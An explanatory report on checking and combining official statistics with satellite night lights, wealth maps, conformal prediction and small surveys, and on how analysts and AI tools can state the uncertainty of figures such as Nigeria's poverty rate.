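A second measurement with different errors can reveal a mistake in an official figure, and combining the two can reduce the error even if the second is no more accurate. Suppose reported growth and an independent estimate each have errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average's error falls to 1.06 points (1.5 ÷ √2). But if both rely on the same faulty price index, it pushes them in the same direction, and averaging doesn't reduce the error they share.

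### Combining reported growth with night lights

*Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) uses night lights as a second measure of economic growth. Satellites record light without any price index or business survey, so their errors should be unrelated to those in the national accounts.

The three economists compared growth in lights with reported GDP growth in 113 low- and middle-income countries between 1992–93 and 2005–06. Where lights grew by an extra 10%, GDP typically grew by an extra 3%. They used this link to predict each country's growth from its lights, then combined the prediction with the official figure:

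estimated growth = w × reported growth + (1 − w) × growth predicted from lights

The best weight w makes the expected error as small as possible. It depends on the variance of the error in each source:

w = variance of the lights error ÷ (variance of the lights error + variance of the reported error)

Henderson and colleagues couldn't calculate these variances from the data alone, so they assumed that 90% of the variation in reported growth is real in countries with better statistics. They compared these countries with the 30 that had the lowest World Bank ratings for their national accounts. For growth over the whole 13 years, the estimated error variances were about 0.035 for lights, 0.006 for reported growth in the better-rated countries and 0.037 for reported growth in the worst-rated ones. The weight on reported growth is therefore 0.85 in the better-rated countries and 0.48 in the worst-rated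 ones. For the worst-rated countries, these variances imply that combining the sources cuts the typical error from about 1.5 percentage points of annual growth to 1.0.

The weights depend heavily on the assumption that 90% of the variation in the better-rated countries' official figures is real. If all of it were real, the worst-rated countries' official figures would get a weight of 0.56. If only 60% were real, they would get 0.26. A parallel study by Chen and Nordhaus gave lights less weight.

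Burundi shows how the method works. Official figures put its growth at −0.71% a year over a period that included a civil war. The lights equation predicts 2.89%, and the combined estimate is 1.13%. But the 2.89% contains very little information about Burundi. The equation is

log growth over 13 years = 0.365 + 0.327 × log change in brightness

so it assigns growth of about 2.8% a year to any country whose recorded brightness didn't change. Working backwards, Burundi's brightness rose by less than 2% in 13 years. (Different satellites took the early and late images, so the same reading doesn't mean exactly the same light.) The method mostly moved a doubtful official figure towards a value that is normal for such countries. That is sensible when the official figure is very noisy, but it would be misleading to report that satellites saw Burundi's economy grow.

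For Nigeria, the method combined official growth of 4.04% with a lights-based 1.92% to get 2.94%. The equation implies that Nigeria's recorded brightness fell by about 30%. Gas flares at oil fields are a likely reason. In 2000, areas with flares produced 30.7% of the light in sub-Saharan Africa, and Nigeria accounted for 88.8% of that. Henderson and colleagues left these areas out when they compared African regions, but apparently not when they estimated national growth.

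Nigeria's 2014 rebasing also suggests that the correction went the wrong way, since the old series had probably understated growth.

The method also can't remove a bias shared by many countries, such as the overstatement that Martinez estimated for autocracies, because it derives the link between lights and growth from reported GDP.

### Where lights are a poor guide

Lights track economic activity best in places that already have good statistics. Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci (2026), in *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement*, compared newer satellite images with local GDP or income in five countries. In Italy, the United States and, more roughly, Brazil, an area with 10% more light per square kilometre had about 10% more output or income per square kilometre. In Indonesia and Kenya, the difference was much smaller.

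The link also changes with the size of the area. In Indonesia it moved closer to one-for-one when Fiaschi and colleagues combined districts into provinces, so a rule fitted to provinces will be wrong for districts. They offer a general conversion rule based on Brazil, Italy and the United States, but warn against applying it mechanically to poorer, agricultural, informal or dimly lit places.

According to *Illuminating the Global South*, satellites recorded no light in 96.8% of the image squares in Africa in 2012. If a village without electricity doubles its harvest, the satellite records no change. The study combines the old and new satellite systems into one series from 1992 to 2023, using a model trained on data from 2013, when both were recording. The corrected series matches local living standards better, especially for small areas and for changes over time. However, its compilers know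 of no way to recover lights too faint for the old sensors.

They also report conflicting evidence from other studies. Lights followed regional conditions well in India but did not correlate strongly with GDP outside cities in Indonesia, China and South Africa.

Even in lit places, brightness measures some things better than others. *Place-Based Policy from Space* (2026), a study of remote areas in Italy, cites Swedish data in which lights closely followed population density and the number of businesses but were only weakly related to wages. It also warns that changes in processing between versions of satellite data can look like changes on the ground. Analysts should therefore take a whole series from one version, as they should with GDP.

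Lights can also understate a slump. Indonesia's GDP fell by 13% in the 1998 financial crisis, but its recorded brightness fell by only 6%.

### How precise a satellite wealth map is

Newer maps use daytime images as well as lights, and predict household wealth instead of GDP. In *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Chi, Fang and colleagues (2021) mapped 135 countries in squares 2.4 kilometres wide. They trained a model to predict wealth from satellite images, phone network data and Facebook connectivity data, using surveys of about 1.5 million households in 56 countries. When checked against separate government surveys, the map explained 76% of the differences in wealth between squares in Togo, but only 50% in Nigeria. Both governments used the estimates to direct cash payments during the pandemic, so errors in the map could affect who received money.

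Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) measured how large such errors are in *Beyond Point Predictions*. They trained a model to predict wealth from satellite images of about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, surveyed between roughly 1990 and 2020. Wealth was measured by the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed assets to 100 for one with all of them, including a car, a television and a flush toilet. The model explained 75% of the variation in wealth between neighbourhoods, close to the best result in eight recent papers.

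A model that explains 75% of the variance is less precise than it sounds. It leaves 25% unexplained, so its typical error is still half (√0.25) of what it would be if the model guessed the average everywhere. The median 90% prediction interval was 28.7 points wide. An interval that wide around the average neighbourhood would run from 18.1 to 46.8, which covers both homes with basic floors and few durable goods and homes with televisions and refrigerators.

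Part of this width comes from the surveys, which interview only 20 to 30 households per neighbourhood. Their averages therefore contain random error that no model could predict, and the intervals for neighbourhoods' true wealth could be somewhat narrower.

### Conformal prediction step by step

The model's own 90% intervals contained the surveyed value only 79.5% of the time. Pettersson and colleagues corrected them with conformal prediction. The following example uses invented numbers:

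1. Train the model to predict a low and a high value for each neighbourhood, with a 5% chance that its wealth lies below the low value and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one.
2. Set aside 99 surveyed neighbourhoods that played no part in the training. These are the calibration sample.
3. Calculate how far each surveyed value lies outside its predicted interval. If the interval is 20 to 40 and the survey found 46, the miss is 6. If the survey found 37, the value is 3 points inside the interval, so the miss is −3.
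4. Sort the 99 misses from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 4.
5. Widen every new interval by 4 points at both ends, so that 20 to 40 becomes 16 to 44.

If a new neighbourhood resembles the 99, its miss is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when combined with theirs. So there is a 90% chance that its miss is no larger than 4, in which case the widened interval contains its wealth. The correction works for any model and any distribution of errors. After it was applied, the intervals contained the surveyed value 90.0% of the time.

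The guarantee holds only on average, so coverage can still be poor in some groups of places, such as cities.

### Letting the model answer "indeterminate"

Aid programmes often need a yes or no answer, such as whether a neighbourhood is below a poverty line. With the line at 20 on the wealth index, Pettersson and colleagues first classified each neighbourhood by the model's central prediction for it. This wrongly placed 20% of poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13% of the others below it. Their results imply that about 350 of every 1,000 neighbourhoods were poor, and about 70 of them would have lost their aid.

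Their alternative classifies a neighbourhood only if its whole interval lies on one side of the line, and otherwise labels it "indeterminate". They adjust the two ends of the interval separately. The poor neighbourhoods in the calibration sample determine how far to lower the bottom end, so that at most 5% of poor places have intervals entirely above the line. The neighbourhoods above the line determine the top end in the same way. Ordinary conformal intervals also account for errors that don't change the classification, so they leave many more places indeterminate.

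| Method | Poor places wrongly cleared | Other places wrongly flagged | Places classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central prediction | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Ordinary conformal intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Separate adjustment for each side | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

Pettersson and colleagues propose an aid programme that pays neighbourhoods clearly below the line, gives nothing to those clearly above it, and sends surveyors only to the remaining 31%, whose status is unclear.

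Suppose a country has 10,000 neighbourhoods, 2,500 of them eligible, and a budget of $1 million. A survey costs $100 per neighbourhood. Dividing the budget equally among all the neighbourhoods would give each $100, while surveying them all would use the whole budget. Under the plan, the model might exclude 5,000 neighbourhoods, 125 of them wrongly, and approve 1,500 directly, 300 of them wrongly. Surveying the other 3,500 would then cost $350,000 and identify the 1,175 eligible ones among them. That would leave $650,000, or about $243 for each of the 2,675 approved neighbourhoods. With perfect information, each eligible neighbourhood would get $400.

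In simulations for 17 countries, the plan delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than the other workable strategies, whether it allowed 0% or 30% of eligible places to miss out. But the simulations, like the example, set the budget equal to the cost of surveying the whole country, so a full survey would leave no money for aid. A programme with ten times the budget would gain much less from skipping surveys.

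### Why predictions make poor places look richer

Models that minimise error tend to pull unusual values towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) gives the example of a place with a wealth score of 80 whose image resembles those of thousands of places that score about 70, so the safest prediction is close to 70. Shrinkage therefore affects even a perfectly trained model. If the model explains 75% of the variation, it will, on average, show only 75% of the true gap between two places.

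In one set of satellite models, predictions rose by 0.79 points for each extra point of surveyed wealth. If the average score is 30, a neighbourhood with a true score of 10 gets a prediction of about 14, and one with a true score of 70 gets about 62. A programme that raises wealth by 10 points will seem to have raised it by 7.9.

The simplest correction fits a straight line to places that were surveyed but not used for training. Here the line is

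prediction = 6.3 + 0.79 × true score

An analyst then reverses this distortion by subtracting 6.3 from each prediction and dividing by 0.79. A prediction of 14.2 becomes 10 again. Dividing by 0.79 also makes the random errors 27% larger, so the correction suits comparisons between large groups of places. For a single neighbourhood, the original prediction usually has the smaller error.

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud propose that one team make and correct a map that many others can use to evaluate programmes without new surveys, an approach they call "one map, many trials". In their simulation, uncorrected predictions recovered 54% of each programme's effect, while the straight-line correction recovered about 101%. On real World Bank and Chinese aid projects, the uncorrected predictions scored 0.958, where 1 is a perfect match with the surveys, so they needed much less correction.

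They prefer a second correction, based on a formula by the statistician Maurice Tweedie, which scored 0.998 on the real projects. It adds a term that depends on how common each predicted value is, then divides by the shrinkage factor, but their experiments left out the division. As printed, the added term averages zero within each group, so it can't change the difference between groups that did and didn't receive aid. The software may use a different version of the formula, so anyone using this correction should check the code first. The straight-line version doesn't have this problem.

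Both corrections assume that the programme doesn't affect the prediction errors. If an aid project installs street lights, the model may predict that the neighbourhood has become richer even if its households have gained nothing, and neither correction will remove this error.

### Correcting many predictions with a small survey

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small new survey to correct the average of many predictions:

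corrected average = average prediction for all unsurveyed places − average of (prediction − measurement) in the surveyed places

Suppose a model predicts an average wealth score of 34 for a country's 10,000 neighbourhoods. Surveyors visit 100 more, chosen at random. The model's average prediction for these is 33, but the survey finds 29. The model is 4 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 34 − 4 = 30. The survey alone would have given 29 because it happened to include slightly poorer places than average, which the predictions correct for.

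The combined estimate is also more precise. If wealth has a standard deviation of 16 points across neighbourhoods, a survey of 100 neighbourhoods has a 90% margin of error of 2.6 points. If the model explains 75% of the variation, its errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the combined estimate's margin of error falls to 1.3 points. A survey alone would need about 400 neighbourhoods to match that.

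The model must not have trained on the surveyed places, or its errors there will look too small. The correction also applies only to the average, so an analyst who wants estimates for each province needs enough surveyed places in each one. In the test on aid projects, prediction-powered inference with new survey data for 10% of places had a slightly larger average error than the uncorrected predictions (0.73 against 0.69). With more new data, it did better than all the other methods.

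### What the calibration sample has to get right

All these corrections assume that the surveyed places resemble the places where the analyst uses the model. Suppose an analyst calibrates a 90% conformal interval in one region and uses it in another, where the model's errors are 1.5 times as large. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the interval will contain only about 73% of values in the second region.

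Such differences are common. Chi and colleagues found larger errors in places far from any surveyed area, and models trained in one country worked best in neighbouring ones. Pettersson and colleagues therefore recommend using a small, recent survey in each region where a programme uses the model, and repeating it as conditions change.

The survey also has to be sound, because prediction-powered inference moves the estimate towards the survey's measurements, including any bias in them. Suppose the sampling frame misses new, poor settlements, so the survey overstates average wealth by 2 points. In the example above, the survey's own 90% interval would still contain the true average about 65% of the time. The corrected estimate has the same bias, but a good model narrows its interval, which would then contain the true average only about 21% of the time.

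### The survey programme behind the maps

Both wealth maps were trained on data from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), and *Illuminating the Global South* used DHS data to test its lights series in 34 African countries. The DHS programme interviews households in poorer countries about health, births, deaths and possessions. The US government paid for much of it for four decades but withdrew its support in February 2025. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports that this ended a five-year contract worth $236.8 million and halted more than two dozen surveys.

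The programme survives in a smaller form. According to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), the Gates Foundation gave $39 million and Bloomberg Philanthropies $4 million. The Gates grant averages $13 million a year over three years, compared with about $47 million a year under the US contract. Governments and other donors also pay for individual surveys. By May 2026, 15 surveys were under way and six new datasets had come out within six months. The DHS Program says the interim money covers only some of its services. More than 470 past surveys remain available, according to *New Year, New Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), a post on its blog.

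Nobody has settled on a permanent replacement. The Gates grant ends in 2028, and a United Nations task force plans to report in March 2027 on long-term options, including oversight by the UN Statistical Commission, regional arrangements and an independent consortium. PRB describes AI tools that would process survey data and draft reports. They could make surveys cheaper, but interviewers would still have to visit households.

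The surveys also supplied 57% of the data on deaths of children under five that the UN used for the least developed countries in its 2024 population estimates, and in some countries 80% to 90% of all the data. If they stop, the UN will have to extrapolate more, and new wealth maps will have to rely on older calibration samples.

Funding affects independence too. At the meeting PRB reports on, a Nigerian researcher argued that governments need to start paying for the surveys themselves. That might make the surveys more secure, but a ministry that pays for a survey could also influence it. In Africa, household surveys exposed inflated school and vaccination records, and a survey controlled by the ministry that keeps those records would be a weaker check.

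### Language models in place of survey respondents

Some researchers are testing whether language models can predict what a survey would find. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked four models to estimate how people in 125 countries would answer when asked what share of their compatriots would give money to fight climate change. They compared the estimates with a Gallup poll of about 130,000 people conducted in 2021 and 2022. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all much less capable than today's best.

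Claude came closest, missing by about 5 percentage points on average, about the same as a simple regression fitted to the poll. But the best results depended on other survey data. Claude missed by 7.6 points when given only a country's name, and by 5.4 points when the prompt also included the share of people there who had told Gallup they would give money themselves. The same information made GPT-4o mini and Gemini less accurate because they relied on it too heavily. The experiment therefore shows that a model can help fill in one missing question in a country that has already held a poll, but it is weaker evidence that a model can replace the poll.

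All four models made larger errors for poorer countries and for countries where fewer people use the internet. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute this to the models' training data, which contain less about such places. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but an analyst would need new polls to check.

Prediction-powered inference could also correct a language model's answers, but only with polls from countries where the model makes similar errors. Suppose a model overstates support for a policy by 2 points in well-connected countries and by 8 points in poorly connected ones. A correction based only on polls from the first group would subtract 2 points everywhere and leave the second group's estimates 6 points too high. A small local poll would do better, because a random sample of 300 people answering a yes-or-no question is off by about 2 points on average, less than half of Claude's average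 error.

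## Telling decision-makers how uncertain a figure is

An analyst may spend weeks tracing, testing and correcting a figure, but a minister will usually see only a single number. A minister who reads "34.8% of Nigerians were poor in 2022" cannot tell whether the figure is a survey result or an extrapolation. A better statement gives the figure, how it was produced, how far it could be from the true value, and the direction of any suspected bias. It should also say whether the decision would change within that range, because a wide range does no harm if every value in it leads to the same decision.

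### Building a range for one poverty rate

Suppose an adviser asks a chatbot for Nigeria's 2022 poverty rate before the new survey comes out. The World Bank's extrapolated estimate is 34.8%. Putting a range around that figure requires a record of how far off similar estimates have been.

To make such a record, an analyst takes countries with two comparable surveys and extrapolates the first to the year of the second without using the second's results. The gap is the surveyed rate minus the extrapolated one. Mahler, Castaneda Aguilar and Newhouse tested several methods this way in *Nowcasting Global Poverty*. Scaling the last survey by a fraction of growth in GDP per person did nearly as well as machine learning on large datasets, so a more complex model probably won't remove the need for a range.

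The World Bank's *Off target?* checks the Bank's pandemic nowcasts of poverty against later surveys, in 54 countries for 2020 and 50 for 2021. The global error was fairly small, partly because errors in different countries cancelled out. Most countries' nowcasts were close, but a few missed badly. In Brazil the economy shrank in 2020 and the Bank predicted more poverty, but the government paid cash to 67 million people and poverty fell. In 2021 the economy recovered, but the payments largely stopped and poverty rose. In Kenya the Bank predicted that extreme poverty would fall in 2021, but the survey showed it rising by about one percentage point, partly because growth came from services, which do little for the rural poor.

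Those errors are a poor match for Nigeria. They cover changes over one year, while the Nigerian estimate covered four. They include mistakes in GDP forecasts, which an extrapolation from published GDP avoids. They also come mostly from other regions. Of 62 countries in Europe and Latin America, 34 had a survey for 2020, compared with 6 of 70 in the Middle East and North Africa, sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. An analyst would do better to use errors from four-year gaps in poorer countries, even if there are only a couple of dozen.

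Suppose there are 19, with these gaps in percentage points (the numbers are invented):

−5, −4, −3, −3, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8

If Nigeria resembles these countries, then by the ranking argument used in conformal prediction, its own gap has an 18 in 20 (90%) chance of lying between −5 and 8 percentage points. Adding these two values to 34.8% gives a range of about 30% to 43%.

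The 19 gaps average +0.8, which suggests that the extrapolations were slightly too low. But the average has a standard error of 0.8, so this is too weak to count as a bias. The method itself gives a better clue, because it assumes that everyone's welfare grew at the same rate. The chatbot's answer could then read:

> An estimated 35% of Nigerians lived below the World Bank's international poverty line in 2022 (probable range 30% to 43%), based on a 2018 survey that the Bank updated using economic growth. The true rate is likely to be higher if growth went mainly to better-off households. Even if the rate were 30%, a programme with places for 20 million people would leave out most poor Nigerians. A programme for all of them would need 65 million to 93 million places.

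The answer should also give the poverty line in dollars, since the Bank has raised it. Once the survey result of 41.8% is out, the answer should lead with that and mention 34.8% only as the estimate it replaced. (The survey result lies inside the range, but with invented gaps this is no evidence that the method works.)

### How people react to a stated range

Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust the number and whoever produced it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five British experiments with 5,780 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

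In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.52 for the number alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between the number alone and the range could be due to chance.

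The table pools the four online experiments. It gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

| Effect on | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Readers who saw the word "estimated" before a number and readers who didn't thought the number was equally certain, so "an estimated 34.8%" conveys hardly more uncertainty than "34.8%".

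People noticed that a number had a range, but when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range's width in the second experiment, people found the number about equally uncertain. A minister might therefore react to "30% to 43%" much as to "34% to 36%", which is a good reason to explain what the range means for the decision.

The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website, where some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". They rated the figure as slightly less certain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. These readers had chosen to take part, and most already trusted the statisticians.

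All these ranges were for figures from fairly good sources. The experiments didn't test how readers respond when they are also told that the evidence is poor, for example because the last survey is old. Their trust in the number probably should fall in that case. The texts were also written like news reports, and people may react differently to a range from a chatbot, especially if they have caught it making mistakes.

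*Communicating Data Uncertainty* (Galvão and Mitchell, 2022) reports two randomised surveys of British adults about GDP figures. More than 3,000 people took part in 2018, when the latest growth figure was 1.5%, and more than 4,000 in August 2020, when it was −21.7%. A control group saw a text like the usual press release from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Other groups also saw a verbal warning, a numerical range or a chart.

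Even people in the control group gave, on average, only about a 50% chance that GDP had changed by exactly the published amount. When asked how high or low the actual figure could be without surprising them, they typically gave a range 1 point wide in 2018 and 10 points wide in 2020, whereas past revisions imply a 90% range of about 2.6 points. Numerical ranges and charts brought people's guesses closer to that range, while verbal warnings had little effect.

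Most people still struggled with the probabilities. Only about 10% of the control group chose the correct probability for a given interval from seven options, fewer than would have by guessing at random. The most effective formats raised that share by 3 to 7 percentage points. About a quarter of the control group blamed revisions on vested interests in the ONS or the government, but showing ranges didn't reduce trust in the ONS.

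### Manski's case and the Bank of England's practice

The economist Charles Manski (2015) points out in *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics* that statistical offices usually publish a single number with no measure of error. Users may then take the number as exact or guess at a margin of error themselves. Manski calls the false precision of such figures "incredible certitude".

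Manski distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Transitory uncertainty shrinks as more data arrive, as when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis replaces trend projections with survey results. Permanent uncertainty stays in the final figure, for example because some households refused to answer. Conceptual uncertainty concerns what a number means, such as whether a poverty rate based on income is comparable with one based on consumption. An analyst can estimate transitory uncertainty from past revisions, but permanent uncertainty is much harder to estimate because no later release reveals it.

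The ONS has said it doesn't publish an error margin for GDP because the figure combines many sources, some of which aren't random samples. No other statistical office in the G7 publishes one either. In April 2020, however, the ONS proposed 68% ranges based on past revisions.

The Bank of England has published ranges for past GDP growth since November 2007, without waiting for the ONS to do so. Galvão and Mitchell (2023), in *Real-Time Perceptions of Historical GDP Data Uncertainty*, know of only one other institution that regularly publishes them, Sweden's Riksbank. In February 2018 the official estimate of growth over the previous year was 1.5%. The Bank put the standard deviation of its uncertainty at 1.1 percentage points, which implies a 95% range of −0.7% to 3.7% and about a 9% chance that the economy had shrunk.

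Galvão and Mitchell tested the Bank's 68% ranges against the figures the ONS published three years after its first estimates. When the Bank had only a first estimate to work from, its ranges contained the later figure 68% of the time, as they should. For figures nearly three years old, the ranges contained the later figure 97% of the time. Either the Bank's ranges for older figures were too wide, or the Bank was also allowing for errors that revisions never correct.

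A much simpler method did almost as well for first estimates. It shifts the official figure by the average past revision and sets the width of the range from the standard deviation of past revisions. Its 68% ranges contained the later figure 61% of the time, and with only 31 quarters of data, the gap could easily be due to chance. The Bank's judgement helped most during the 2008–09 recession, when revisions were unusually hard to predict. An office with a small staff could publish a useful range from a spreadsheet of its past revisions.

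The growth fan chart in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (November 2026) still allows for future revisions to past data. The Bank expects the revised figure to fall in the darkest central band only 30 times in 100.

### Objections to ranges

Decision-makers may ignore a range. The experiments partly support this, since people hardly distinguished narrow ranges from wide ones. Ministers are more likely to notice a consequence, such as whether a programme needs 65 million places or 93 million, so an analyst should include the consequence with the range.

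A single figure lets officials overlook uncertainty, although a range may give them an excuse to do nothing. Suppose a donor funds countries where more than 40% of people are poor. It would turn Nigeria down based on a poverty estimate of 34.8%, but the range shows that Nigeria may qualify. The donor could pay for a survey, much as an aid programme can send surveyors to places that a model labels "indeterminate", or it could start with the poorest states. If the decision can't wait, a smaller or more gradual response may be sensible. Some economic theory recommends that central banks still respond to uncertain data, but less strongly as the uncertainty grows.

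Opponents of a statistical office could quote its range as proof that its staff don't know what they are doing. Offices that publish single numbers already face such attacks, as BEA did over its growth revision in November 2026. BEA's past revisions implied that the second estimate would probably lie between 2.5% and 4.5%. If BEA had printed that range in October, journalists could have seen at once that the new figure of 4.3% was inside it, though this wouldn't have stopped a president determined to call the first figure fake.

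The best evidence on contested figures comes from the fourth experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, which used migration statistics and a nationally representative British sample. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the statistics less than people with positive attitudes, though both groups reacted to stated uncertainty in much the same way. But no politician was attacking the figures during the experiment, so it could not show whether stating uncertainty is riskier when one is.

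A chatbot that tells millions of users that a government's growth figure is too high takes a side in a political dispute, and its developer may not know the country well enough to defend the claim. But quoting only the official figure can also favour one side, as it would have in Argentina in 2011, when independent analysts disputed the government's inflation rate. Giving both figures and naming their producers leaves more of the judgement to the reader, although someone still has to decide which independent sources to include.

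### Three policies for AI answers

An AI system can repeat the official figure, explain where it came from and add a range, or give its own adjusted estimate. The table applies each option to Nigeria's poverty rate before the new survey, using the invented gaps.

| Policy | Answer | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the figure | 34.8% | Exact retrieval of a named series and version | Users can't tell a survey result from an extrapolation |
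| Add provenance and a range | About 35%, probably 30% to 43%, carried forward from a 2018 survey | Survey date and method for every value, and a record of past errors | The range misses any bias that the past errors don't reveal |
| Adjust the figure | About 36%, after adding the average past gap | A tested, published method and someone accountable for it | A new error may replace the old one |

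Repeating the figure is right when the user wants to know what a statistics office published, for example to settle a forecasting question. A tool like StatGPT can do this reliably if it picks the right series.

For most policy questions, the best default is to give a figure with its provenance and a range. If there is no record of past errors, the system should give the provenance and say that no tested range exists. Otherwise the language model may make one up, and an invented range is worse than none because it looks like the result of a calculation.

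Adjusted estimates have the highest requirements. The Bank of England meets them for UK GDP, where the centre of its range can differ from the official figure if it expects a revision. Galvão and Mitchell found that the Bank's central estimates for recent quarters were typically 3% to 8% more accurate than the official figures available at the time, a gain that could be due to chance. For quarters more than two years old, they were slightly less accurate. A chatbot that improvises a correction for a poorly measured economy is unlikely to do better than an experienced central bank does in a well-measured one. It should give an adjusted figure only if it can name a published source, and should show the official figure alongside.

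### Who should do what

Statistical offices know their own data best, so they should publish a range with each first estimate, or at least a table of past revisions from which others can calculate one. They should also state how much of a figure they imputed and when they last measured the rest.

International databases should include the survey date, method and version with each value. The World Bank is the natural source of ranges for poverty rates because it makes the extrapolations and collects the later surveys. It could publish the gaps between extrapolated and surveyed rates in machine-readable form, by country and number of years extrapolated, and put a range beside every extrapolated rate.

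AI developers need to make sure that a figure's range and survey date reach the user, even in a short answer. They can test this by giving a system figures with both details, asking for one-sentence summaries, and counting how often the summaries include both. They should also publish which of the three policies their system follows by default, so that users know whether a number is official or adjusted.

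The analyst who signs the report has to check that the range comes from a calculation and work out what the decision would be at each end of it. The analyst should put the result next to the figure rather than in an annex. If the decision changes within the range, the analyst should give the value at which it changes. For the donor, that value is 40%, so the minister can ask whether Nigeria's poverty rate is above or below it, and whether a survey to find out would cost less than a wrong decision.
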